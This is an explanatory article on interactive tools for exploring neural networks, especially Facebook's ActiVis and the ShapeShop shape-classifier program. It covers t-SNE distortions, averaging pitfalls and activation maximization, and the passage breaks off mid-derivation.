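# Interactive tools for exploring deep learning models, at industry scale and in small experiments

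## What are interactive tools for looking inside neural networks?

Interactive tools for looking inside neural networks are programs that display a network's internal numbers and let a person explore them by clicking. The user can feed in a photograph or a sentence and watch which parts of the network respond, compare its responses to two groups of examples, or change the training data and see what the network learns instead. Engineers use these tools to look for faults in a model, researchers to form ideas about how it works, and teachers to show beginners what a network is. The tools vary widely in scale. *ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built for the large models on Facebook's machine learning platform, while *ShapeShop* (Hohman, Hodas and Chau, 2017) presents a program that trains small classifiers of drawn shapes while the user waits.

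### Layers, units and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is a collection of units (many writers say neurons), and each unit performs one small calculation. It multiplies every number arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, the bias, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, write the sum for unit $j$ of layer $l$ as

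$$z_j^{(l)} = b_j^{(l)} + \sum_k w_{j,k}^{(l)}\, a_k^{(l-1)}$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $b$ for the bias and $a^{(l-1)}$ for the outputs of the layer before. A common choice of function is $a = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result, the number a unit outputs for a given input, is its activation. Take a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.3. If it receives 0.5 and 1, its activation is 0.3. If the second number rises to 2, the sum falls to −0.7 and the activation is zero.

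Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with more than one of them counts as deep. In a classifier, the last layer has one unit for each possible answer. A final step turns the units' values into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the network's answer is the one with the largest number. Many networks for images contain convolutional layers, in which a small window of weights slides across the picture. Each window produces a grid of activations called a channel, and people usually treat the channel as the unit.

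A network's weights start as random numbers, and a training algorithm adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples with known answers. The result is a very long list of unlabeled numbers. AlexNet, a widely used image classifier of the 2010s, has 60 million of them, as Yosinski, Clune and colleagues note in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation exactly, but it is hard to work out what the activations mean, which is why people call networks black boxes.

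Accuracy, the share of test examples a model gets right, does not settle that. *Position* (2026), an essay on studying how networks change during training, repeats a familiar warning that models often score well on a benchmark by relying on features that predict the answer there but play no causal part in the task. Models with similar scores can also work differently. The shape classifiers of Hohman, Hodas and Chau all passed 99% accuracy but learned quite different versions of the same shapes. Individual errors can be more informative than the score. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, describes a model that estimated population from satellite images. Three of the areas it got badly wrong were an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World, which are full of buildings and activity but have no registered residents. These errors suggest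 that the model was relying on buildings, which the overall error figure does not reveal.

### Instances, subsets, interventions and null models

An instance is one example that the model receives. For a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" is an instance, and its correct label is "number". A subset is a group of instances that the user chooses, such as all questions beginning "What is". Both examples come from Kahng and colleagues, who found that people at Facebook wanted to work with both instances and subsets, because a familiar instance is easy to reason about but going through a large dataset one instance at a time is tedious. For a subset, a tool can show each unit's average activation, which makes groups easy to compare but hides differences within a group.

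Intervening on a network means changing an internal value and observing what happens to the output, whereas reading activations off a screen leaves the network unchanged. Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, give an early example. They trained a small network to pick out the boundaries in an MRI scan of a head and drew each hidden unit at a size that reflected its estimated contribution. They then tested these estimates by deleting four units that looked unimportant, which cut computation by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that deleting or altering a component can show that it matters without showing what it does, and that later parts of a network sometimes make up for the loss.

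A null model is a network known to lack the mechanism a researcher is looking for, which the researcher analyses in the same way for comparison. The simplest is a network with random weights. Rauber and colleagues recorded the activations of a network's last hidden layer for 2,000 images of handwritten digits, then used a method called t-SNE to arrange the images on a flat map, so that images with similar activations landed close together. They scored each map by how many of each image's six nearest neighbours showed the same digit. They expected an untrained network to give a much worse map than the raw pixels, but the raw pixels scored 89.12% and the untrained network 83.78%, and the digits looked about as well separated in both. Training improved the map dramatically. Still, a map with tidy groups of digits is not enough to show that a network has learned to tell digits apart, because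 the untrained network produced such groups too.

### What interaction adds

Interactive tools let viewers choose an input, a subset, a layer or a set of training data, look at the result and choose again, whereas a printed chart shows only what its maker chose to plot. In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) describe a viewer they built for embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words, songs or images. They judged static views generally inadequate because people soon want to switch between views, zoom, filter and inspect details. Users can search for a phrase, list its nearest neighbours, isolate a cluster and redraw the map for those points alone. They can also define an axis by typing two searches. On a collection of common email phrases, this revealed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in a full stop and phrases ending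 in an exclamation mark.

The Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Yosinski and colleagues released in 2015, clearly shows the benefit of interaction. It runs an image classifier on photographs or live webcam video and draws the activations of every layer as they change. One standard way to label a channel is to find the training images that activate it most. For channel 151 in the fifth convolutional layer, the top nine all show human faces. On other pictures, the channel also responded to a cat's face and to lions, which a static figure of the top nine would not show. Users moving in front of the camera could also check that it kept responding as faces changed in size, pose and lighting. None of the classifier's 1,000 classes was "face", so the list of possible outputs gave no reason to expect such a channel. Channel 2 in the same layer responds most strongly to dog faces and also responds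 to flowers on a blanket, though no flower appears among its top nine images.

### From network drawings to browser tools

Tzeng and Ma complained in 2005 that earlier pictures of networks mostly showed weights and connections and ignored the data. In their system, the user picks a point in a brain scan, and the drawing of the network changes to show which inputs counted for that point. Mainly position and brightness counted at one point outside the brain, while nearly every input except the local rate of change in brightness counted at a point inside it. The drawing of their largest example, a spam filter with 82 inputs and 100 hidden units, was so cluttered that they added a separate panel to sort the input words.

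Andrej Karpathy wrote the ConvNetJS library, which trains models entirely inside a browser tab, while he was a doctoral student at Stanford. The *ConvNetJS MNIST demo* reaches about 99% accuracy on handwritten digits within a few minutes. *GAN Lab* (2018), which introduces a later tool for experimenting with image generators, credits Karpathy's demos and Chris Olah's illustrated essays with inspiring many interactive visualizations for novices. One of them was TensorFlow Playground, which Smilkov, Carter and colleagues describe in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017). Its networks take two numbers as input, so the box for each unit can show a small heat map of the unit's response to every possible input in a square. The user changes the number of layers, the learning rate, the noise in the data or half a dozen other settings, presses play, and watches the heat maps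 form. The designers wanted every change to be easy to undo, and their slogan was "You can't break it. We promise." They report that onlookers laughed and even gasped as a network failed to separate two interleaved spirals.

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a tool for large image networks, with thousands of units in a layer and millions of connections. The team designed it over twelve months with six deep learning researchers. It groups similar layers and similar units, displays a few representatives of each group, and bundles the connecting lines. If the automatic grouping puts a colour detector among the stripe detectors, the expert can drag it out. In one overfitted network (one that fit its training examples too closely), CNNVis showed several units that had learned the same feature, a sign that some of them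 were redundant. Users could not feed in their own instances, a gap that Kahng and colleagues set out to fill.

### Production models and tiny ones

By 2017, people were exploring networks in two quite different settings. One was in companies, which build models because their products need them. According to Kahng and colleagues, training data at Facebook often had billions of rows and thousands of features, and the models had many layers and operations. People don't retrain such a model just to see what happens, so users mostly study activations from a trained model, viewing them as averages and samples.

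With a tiny model, the user can see every unit on the screen and run an experiment by changing one thing, training again in seconds or minutes, and comparing the results. But the lesson may not carry over to a model millions of times larger. Smilkov and colleagues hoped that small "research playgrounds" might produce real insights, but acknowledged that new results often need more data and computing power than a browser offers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, still lists the field's confinement to toy models and small fragments of networks among its main problems.

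New tools for tiny models still appear. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) animates the training of a small network. In a study that compared it with six other tools, over 70% of the 31 participants said that it substantially increased their perception of transparency. This is useful in a classroom, but the result measures how clear the network felt to participants, who could still be wrong about what it would do next.

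### Reliable understanding or plausible story

A belief about a model amounts to reliable understanding if it correctly predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs or under intervention. A plausible story fits what the screen showed but is untested or has failed a test. "Channel 151 detects human faces" was a plausible story because it fitted all nine images but failed when the input was a cat. "Channel 151 responds to faces, human or animal" survives that test. It doesn't establish whether or how the classifier uses information about faces, since a network can contain information it doesn't use. Hu and colleagues draw this distinction from both neuroscience and work on artificial networks.

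The open question about all these tools is whether exploring a model on a screen tends to produce the first kind of belief or the second. Defenders say that exploration helps people form hypotheses they would not otherwise have had and catch bugs that a summary score hides. Critics say that viewers find an easy-to-follow display persuasive whether or not the explanation it suggests is true.

Evidence supports the critics' worry. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of popular interpretability methods producing plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a different criticism from the researchers Leavitt and Morcos, who argue that visualizations of a network's components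 often build intuition without yielding a claim that an experiment could refute.

It was possible from the start to make claims that could be proved wrong, though. When their drawing suggested that two of the inputs were unimportant for recognising brain tissue, Tzeng and Ma compared the errors of networks trained on different combinations of inputs. Leaving out either of the two made little difference, and a network with only those two did badly. They thought the drawing gave the user "pointers" but could not explain the learning. Checks like their comparison of errors did not become routine. The 2018 survey by Hohman and colleagues found that builders of visual tools commonly supported them with example use cases and some also ran user studies, but most work from the AI research community included no user study.

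## How does ActiVis work at industrial scale?

ActiVis is a browser-based program that Kahng and colleagues built into FBLearner Flow, the internal platform on which Facebook's engineers trained machine learning models. Facebook began rebuilding its machine learning systems in late 2014 because engineers with little machine learning background struggled to use the old ones. According to Facebook's May 2016 post *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, more than a quarter of the company's engineers had used the platform, they had trained over a million models on it, and its prediction service made more than 6 million predictions per second.

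Most of these people did not design models. Fewer than 150 wrote the workflows, pipelines that each do one job, such as training and evaluating a particular model. Everyone else could pick a workflow from a list, enter the location of the training data and a few settings, and launch it without knowing how the model worked. When training finished, the platform displayed the model's accuracy and other statistics. It already had an interactive display for decision trees, a simpler type of model, and Kahng and colleagues saw neural networks as the natural next step.

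Facebook's engineers noticed that the biggest gains in accuracy often came from quick experiments with features and settings rather than from fundamentally different algorithms. One engineer might run hundreds of experiments before finding an improvement. A tool for looking inside a model is useful here if it helps people choose the next experiment better than they would by trial and error.

### Six design challenges

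From April 2016, the ActiVis team held design sessions with more than 15 Facebook engineers, researchers and data scientists, who described their work and helped to shape the tool. *Designing a Visual Analytics System for Industry-Scale Deep Neural Network Models* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) lists six challenges from these sessions that existing tools did not meet.

Facebook's data caused two of the problems. Its models used several kinds of data, sometimes together. For example, a model that classifies a post might use the text, the attached photos and information about the user. Most earlier visualization research dealt only with images. The training sets were also far too large for tools that plot every instance.

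Facebook's models were deep and wide, and some contained hundreds of operations, while many tools assumed that data flows through a simple chain of layers. Teams also developed new models every day, so a tool that needed special code for each one would have been impractical.

The other two challenges came from how people look for faults. Users defined subsets in many ways. For example, they might group articles by topic, publication date, or a phrase in the text. They also wanted to compare single instances with subsets in the same view. Many kept their own test cases with known correct labels and wanted to see how a new model handled them.

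### A question classifier on the screen

Kahng and colleagues explain the interface through an imagined user, Susan, who is training a model to classify questions by six types of answer, such as numbers and locations. She uses a public dataset of 5,500 labelled questions and a convolutional network whose windows slide along the words of a sentence. She is new to this model and keeps the default training settings.

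ActiVis first displays the computation graph, a diagram of the model that runs from the input on the left to the output on the right. Dark rectangles stand for operations, such as convolution, and circles stand for the data passed between them. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, draws only the operations as nodes and the data as connecting lines, so its diagrams are smaller. Kahng and colleagues gave the data its own nodes because users have to find and click a data node to see its activations. The graph often has more than 100 nodes, so users can zoom in and drag it around.

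Susan clicks on the last hidden layer because she knows from experience that it has a lot to do with a model's performance. Two views open. On the left is the neuron activation matrix, with a column for each neuron and, initially, a row for each of the six categories. A darker circle means a higher average activation. Users can sort the columns by any category. Sorting by location questions, for example, groups the neurons that respond most to them, which makes it easier to spot single questions with a similar pattern. On the right is a t-SNE map with a dot for each question, coloured by its correct category. Pointing at a row highlights its dots on the map, and clicking on a dot adds that question to the matrix as a row.

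The six rows look clearly different from one another, which suggests that the model can tell the categories apart, but the colours on the map overlap, which suggests errors. Susan turns to the instance panel, where each question is a small square, with correctly classified questions on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The fill colour shows the correct category and the border colour shows the model's answer. Many of the questions that ask for a number are misclassified, and their borders show that the model took them for requests for a description. Susan reads them and finds that they often begin with "What is", which is typical of questions that ask for a description but can also introduce a question about a number, such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?"

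She adds two correctly classified and two misclassified number questions to the matrix, and their activation patterns are very different. Some difference was certain, because the output layer computes the answer from the last hidden layer alone. Questions that get different answers must therefore have different activations in that layer. The comparison can still help her see which neurons differ.

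Finally, she groups all the questions that begin with "What is" into a subset, and its row in the matrix has no visible pattern. She suspects that the model has not learned to distinguish the different purposes of these questions, so she trains more models with other settings, such as letting the network look at longer runs of words. Her hypothesis is sensible, but the row is poor evidence for it. "What is" questions belong to several categories, so even a perfect classifier would give them several different patterns, and averaging those patterns would blur them.

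Susan could instead have compared the error rate on "What is" questions with the rate on other questions. She could also have retyped the golf ball question as "How wide is a golf ball?" and checked whether the model gave the right category. Kahng and colleagues end the scenario before she finds out whether the new models do better.

### Averages over millions of instances

To connect a model to ActiVis, a developer adds three function calls to the model's code: preprocess, process and postprocess. The training run then produces the data that ActiVis needs, and a link to the tool appears when training finishes. Computing and storing activations for every data node would take a lot of time and space, so the developer lists the few that people usually care about, such as the last hidden layer. Users can request others later. Developers can also write functions that define subsets of the data,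 which is particularly helpful for images and audio. For example, a function could use an object detector to collect all the images that contain a dog.

The instance panel holds a sample of about 1,000 instances by default, along with any test cases that the user asks for. The subset rows in the matrix draw on the whole dataset, and the program calculates them from two tables of numbers. The first table, $S$, has a row for each instance and a column for each subset, with a 1 where the instance belongs to the subset and a 0 where it does not. The second, $A$, has a row for each instance and a column for each neuron, and its entries are activations. Multiplying the transpose of $S$ (the same table turned on its side, so that subsets become rows) by $A$ adds up each neuron's activations within each subset. The program then normalises the sums, dividing each by the number of instances in the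 subset:

$$M_{jk} = \frac{(S^{T}A)_{jk}}{n_j} = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i S_{ij}A_{ik}$$

Here $M_{jk}$ is the average activation of neuron $k$ over subset $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of instances in that subset. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of instances, and in practice is about as long as testing the model takes. Kahng and colleagues tried the system on a dataset with 5 million training instances and wrote that it could handle any size that FBLearner Flow supported, including billions of instances. With 50 subsets and 100 neurons, ActiVis summarizes those 5 million instances in 5,000 circles. Creating a new subset is slower, because ActiVis has to load the dataset into memory to check which instances qualify.

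Averaging also discards information. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the user compares two subsets of two instances each. Both instances in subset one have activations (0.5, 0.5). The instances in subset two have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The calculation is

$$S^{T}A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

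and dividing by two gives 0.5 everywhere. The user sees two identical rows of mid-grey circles. But in subset one, both neurons respond moderately to every instance, while in subset two, each neuron responds strongly to one instance and not at all to the other. The rest of the network can treat these cases differently. A unit in the next layer with weights 1 and −1, no bias and the function $\max(0, z)$ outputs 0 for both instances in subset one, but outputs 1 and 0 for the instances in subset two.

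### Two discarded designs and a map

Kahng and colleagues designed this interface after users found problems with two earlier versions. The first showed the activations of all layers on one screen, but only for one instance at a time, so users could not compare instances. The second solved that problem by giving instances and subsets the same kind of row, but it also gave every operation its own block of the matrix. This was overwhelming because a complex model can have close to a hundred operations. Some engineers doubted that this design would work for other models, and they usually cared about only a few layers. The final version therefore has a graph for finding a layer and a separate matrix for inspecting its activations.

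The developers added the t-SNE map later, after one researcher asked for more detail about each neuron than its average activation. They first tried adding the variance and distribution of each neuron's activations, but other researchers warned that these could also mislead people because they might miss patterns that involve many neurons at once.

Variance separates the two subsets above because the activations in subset one don't vary. Suppose instead that the instances in subset one had activations (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each neuron would then have the same distribution in both subsets, and so the same average and variance. But the two neurons would be active together in subset one and one at a time in subset two. A display that treats neurons separately can't show this difference, while a map that places each instance according to all its activations can, at least in principle.

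### What a t-SNE map distorts

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. It starts by turning distances into shares. For each instance $i$, every other instance $j$ gets a share

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two instances' activations. Nearby instances get large shares, distant ones get almost nothing, and the shares for each $i$ add up to 1. The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the share falls as the distance grows. The program chooses it separately for each instance to match a setting called the perplexity, which roughly fixes how many neighbours each instance has. The program then averages the shares that each pair of instances gives each other, places the dots on a flat surface, and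 computes shares for the dots with a formula that falls off more slowly. It moves the dots in small steps to bring the two sets of shares as close together as it can.

t-SNE is best at recovering clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that it recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. However, clusters on the map are not necessarily well separated in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that nobody can tell from the map how strong the original clusters are.

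The proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance doesn't change the shares. The addition multiplies every exponential for instance $i$ by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The map therefore stays the same.

Suppose the activations for two groups of questions are at a distance of 1 from others in their own group and 3 from those in the other group. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.64 and 31.76. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups are separated, compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group, and has a maximum of 1. Here it falls from 0.67 to 0.004, which indicates almost no separation, but t-SNE draws the same map.

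Bergam and colleagues did the same with real data on 2,638 cells. They built a second dataset with barely separated clusters, and its map was hard to tell from the original. The second dataset kept each cell's neighbours in the same order, so in this case the map exaggerated the gaps between groups but did not misrepresent which cells were closest to which. However, they cite a separate proof indicating that any two-dimensional map must misrepresent neighbours for almost all datasets.

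This affects one of the uses that Kahng and colleagues propose for ActiVis, which is viewing several layers at once to compare them. The maps for three successive layers of the question classifier show the categories forming clearer clusters towards the output. The layers probably separate the categories step by step, since training a classifier encourages this, but the widening gaps on the maps can't confirm it. A silhouette score computed from each layer's activations would be a better check.

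The overlapping colours on Susan's map are also weaker evidence that her categories overlap than they seem. Linderman and Steinerberger's result suggests that the map would have shown very well separated categories, but real data often doesn't meet the conditions of such theorems. Bergam and colleagues cite an earlier study of real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show.

A single instance can also distort a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters, and t-SNE showed both. When they added one point in the middle of the data, the clusters vanished from the map. They also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had turned into lists of numbers. Adding 220 specially placed points roughly halved the map's silhouette score. They chose these points to disrupt the map, so ordinary data may behave better.

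For an engineer looking for odd instances, t-SNE's handling of outliers matters more. It gives even the most distant instance some neighbours, so it tends to pull outliers towards the rest. In a sample of 5,050 points from a financial fraud dataset, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent points in with the others. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects data onto the directions in which it varies most, kept them mostly apart. But Bergam and colleagues note that t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which may help to filter out noise when the data has many dimensions.

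In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers for misuse of t-SNE and UMAP, a similar method. They found that analysts frequently use these methods to study how clusters relate to one another, although the distances between clusters on the map often do not reflect the original ones. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple projections such as PCA much more often, while t-SNE and UMAP are more common in visual analytics systems. ActiVis is a visual analytics system that uses t-SNE.

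### What three employees did with ActiVis

To find out whether ActiVis helped, Kahng and colleagues met with three Facebook employees, whom they call Bob, Dave and Carol, for 60 minutes each. They spent the first 20 minutes asking about the person's usual work and then introduced the tool, so nobody had more than about 40 minutes with it. All three explored text classifiers from their own work, using their own data and thinking aloud.

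Bob, a software engineer, was choosing between models that detect what a person wants from a short text, such as "I need a ride". He began with the computation graph and found where the model adds padding, the filler that makes short texts as long as the others. In a convolutional layer, he noticed that some words produced high activations while others he had expected to matter did not. Kahng and colleagues write that this helped him identify words that might be more effective for classification. Both Bob and Dave, a newer engineer who prepared training data, liked being able to check the model on their own test cases.

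Carol, a data scientist, found that some texts with very different content had similar activations and that some neurons did not respond at all. She hypothesised that different training settings would improve the model, so she decided to change them.

The matrix can reliably identify Carol's silent neurons. If a layer uses the function $\max(0, z)$, its activations can't be negative, so an average of zero means that the neuron output zero for every instance in the subset. Deleting these neurons is less certain to improve the model, because it doesn't change the model's answers on those instances. Any gain in accuracy would have to come from retraining.

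Kahng and colleagues do not report whether Carol's new settings helped or whether Bob's words proved useful. They also did not compare ActiVis with any alternative, such as the platform's ordinary statistics. Even if Carol's next model had been better, it would have been hard to tell whether ActiVis was the reason, because Facebook's engineers ran thousands of experiments a day and some would have succeeded without anyone looking inside a model.

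The paper also presents a usage scenario about Alice, a fictional research scientist rather than a fourth participant. Kahng and colleagues based the scenario on discussions with several teams. Alice works on ranking models, which can recommend content to users. She sees that many neurons have average activations close to zero, so she trains models with fewer neurons and finds that some perform better. This improvement is not based on measurements.

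An average close to zero also needs more care than an average of exactly zero. A neuron that outputs 5 for one instance in 1,000 and 0 for the rest averages 0.005, but it could still be essential for recognising a rare case. Alice then defines subsets from 50 important features and finds a neuron that responds strongly to only one of them, so she thinks it may have predictive power. But in a matrix that size, some cells will stand out by chance.

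### After ActiVis

Kahng and colleagues planned a long-term study of how ActiVis affected work at Facebook, including whether engineers who saw many inactive neurons would then choose smaller layers. No such study seems to have appeared. Two years later, Georgia Tech's notice *PhD Defense by Minsuk Brian Kahng* (2019) reported that Facebook had deployed ActiVis, but it mentions no research on the tool's effects. It also reports that more than 70,000 people had used the demo of GAN Lab, Kahng's teaching tool, but gives no user count for ActiVis.

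Facebook's later public work on understanding models centred on Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks. Captum calculates attributions, which estimate how much each input or neuron contributed to a particular output. ActiVis shows only activations, and a neuron can have a high activation but little effect on the output if the weights that follow it are close to zero.

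One of Captum's methods, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input called the baseline, such as a black image. It changes the baseline into the real input step by step, measures how sensitive the output is to each input number at each step, and adds up the results to get each number's attribution. The attributions should sum to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* demonstrates this on a toy network with three inputs, which receive attributions of −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01. Their sum matches the network's output, which is 3.15 lower than for a baseline of zeros. A related method shows that nearly all of this difference passes through one of the three hidden neurons.

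Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, warn that visual explanations can be misleading, and for that reason the library includes two measures for checking attributions. One of them, infidelity, tests whether attributions correctly predict what happens when the input changes:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi - \big(F(x) - F(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ the input, $\Phi$ the attributions and $I$ a random change to the input. The first term is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the second is the actual change. A score of zero means every prediction was right. The other measure, maximum sensitivity, is how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly.

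The infidelity score depends heavily on the choice of $I$. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used integrated gradients to highlight the important words in six short film reviews, and the infidelity was 0.00 for all of them. But the random changes were very small, and if they barely affected the output, attributions of zero for every word would have scored almost as well.

Captum also came with an interactive viewer, Captum Insights, which Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum* introduced as an early release. Users could choose a sample of instances, switch between attribution methods and see which parts of an input counted for or against each possible answer. For a model that answers questions about pictures, the viewer also showed whether the image or the question contributed more. Captum's developers have since retired the viewer but still release new versions of the library. *Using Captum to Explain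 Generative Language Models* (2023) extends the library to models that write text.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later published another interactive viewer, *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). It traces a language model's prediction back through the layers and displays only the parts that mattered for that prediction. When a user clicks on a block of neurons, the tool lists those that contributed most to the result, whereas some earlier tools listed those with the highest activations. The team tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters and suggested using it to form or check hypotheses, such as whether a model calculates the answer to a sum or recalls it from memory. Like Kahng and colleagues, they did not compare people who used the tool with people who did not.

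## What can ShapeShop's small experiments teach?

ShapeShop trains a new model each time the user clicks a button, whereas ActiVis displays models that engineers have already trained. Hohman and colleagues presented ShapeShop in 2017 as "Late-Breaking Work" at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and called it ongoing work. They planned to recruit deep learning researchers to evaluate it, but their paper contains no user study and mentions no repeated runs.

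### From shapes to pictures

In the first of four numbered steps, the user selects training images from a menu of 18, each 28 by 28 pixels. Sixteen are black-and-white squares, circles, triangles and lines in various positions, some solid and some hollow. The other two are random noise and blurred noise. Each selected image becomes its own class, so the user has to choose at least two.

The second step is to choose one of two networks. One is a multilayer perceptron, which connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and has two hidden layers of 128 units. The other is a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers. Both end with the usual softmax step, which makes the outputs add up to 1. With two classes, the perceptron has 117,250 weights and biases, and AlexNet has about 500 times as many.

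In the third step, the user chooses settings, such as how many times the network goes through the training data, and then clicks "Train and Visualize". ShapeShop makes ten copies of each selected image, adds a little random noise to each copy, and trains the network to tell the classes apart. It then draws one picture per class, which is supposed to show what the network has learned about that class, and gives each picture a score.

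Hohman and colleagues report over 99% accuracy for every model, but this is very easy to reach. The noise changes each pixel by at most 1% of the difference between black and white, so ShapeShop's test shapes are almost identical to its training shapes. A network that had only memorised the originals would also reach that accuracy.

### Activation maximization

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit a set of images. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image to suit the network. The program starts from some image, such as an all-black one, and calculates how much the chosen output would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. This list of numbers, one per pixel, is the gradient. The program adds a small multiple of it to the image and repeats:

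$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_x\, p_k(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $p_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, $g_t$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. ShapeShop also rescales the gradient to a standard size at each step and stops when the output for the class exceeds 0.99.

The same calculation works for a single unit. A unit with weights 2 and −1 has the gradient (2, −1) while its activation is above zero. If its inputs are 0.5 and 1 and its activation is 0.3, one step of size 0.1 changes the inputs to 0.7 and 0.9 and raises the activation to 0.8. Each further step adds another 0.5, and nothing in the rule keeps the inputs within the range they had in training.

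The method goes back at least to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. In a University of Washington lecture, Lee (2022) describes its best-known use, a 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues that generated images for individual neurons of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. ShapeShop runs on the Keras software library, whose tutorial *Visualizing what convnets learn* applies the method to one channel of another classifier, ResNet50V2. Researchers often add terms that make the pictures look more realistic. Hohman and colleagues left these out because they wanted to know what the network had learned rather than make realistic pictures.

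An image that gets a high score doesn't have to look like its class. Athitsos, in *Gradient Ascent*, uses the same procedure to alter real photographs until ResNet50V2 mislabels them. Hohman and colleagues show a picture for "ocean liner" from VGG16, also a large classifier, that contains a ship and an unidentifiable object that may be the Statue of Liberty or a distant building. They conclude that the network has learned to treat this object as typical of ocean liners. That's plausible, since many photographs of liners could include a harbour, but they could have tested it by editing the object out of real photographs and checking whether the network became less confident.

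ShapeShop scores each picture by comparing it with the original shape. The score is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

$$r = \left|\frac{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}\right|$$

The sums run over the pixels, $v_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the picture, $s_i$ is its brightness in the original shape, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means a perfect match apart from overall brightness and contrast. Because of the absolute value, a photographic negative of the shape also scores 1.

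### Lines, circles and noise

Hohman and colleagues describe their experiments through an imagined user, as the ActiVis paper does with Susan. The user first trains a network on two classes, a vertical and a horizontal line, and generates a picture of each class from a black starting image. Each picture shows the other class's line as a dark band. This surprises the user, who thinks a line should be defined by a straight path rather than by the absence of another path.

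The user then adds a solid circle and a hollow circle and trains again. The dark bands fade, and the two line pictures score 0.52 and 0.53. Hohman and colleagues say these scores are higher than before the circles were added, but give no figures for the two-class network. Adding the two noise classes raises the scores to 0.59 and 0.57. They conclude that more diverse data helped the network learn more accurate "semantics", meaning something closer to what people understand by a line.

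In a second experiment, the user trains a perceptron and a convolutional network on four shapes and the two noise classes. The perceptron's pictures capture some qualities of the shapes. The convolutional network's pictures show each shape's distinctive features more clearly, such as the corners of the square, which the circle lacks. Hohman and colleagues write that this confirms the user's expectations.

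### A rival explanation for the fading bands

A much simpler classifier also produces dark bands that fade as the number of classes grows, and this follows from its arithmetic. The classifier has no hidden layers. For each class $j$, it has a list of weights $w_j$, one per pixel. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the products to get a value for the class, and applies softmax to the values. There are $K$ equally common classes, each with one image $x_j$.

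If the weights start at zero, the classifier gives every class the same probability, $1/K$. The standard training rule then adds each image to a class's weights in proportion to how far the class's probability for that image was too low, and subtracts the image if the probability was too high. After one step of size $\eta$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_i \left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{K}\right)x_i = \frac{\eta}{K}\,(x_j - \bar x)$$

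where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar x$ is the mean of all the images. So the weights for each class are proportional to its own image minus the mean of all images. The first step of activation maximization from a black image moves in exactly this direction, so the picture starts out as a copy of $x_j - \bar x$. The mean contains every image, including the class's own, so separating them gives

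$$x_j - \bar x = \frac{K-1}{K}\,x_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\neq j} x_i$$

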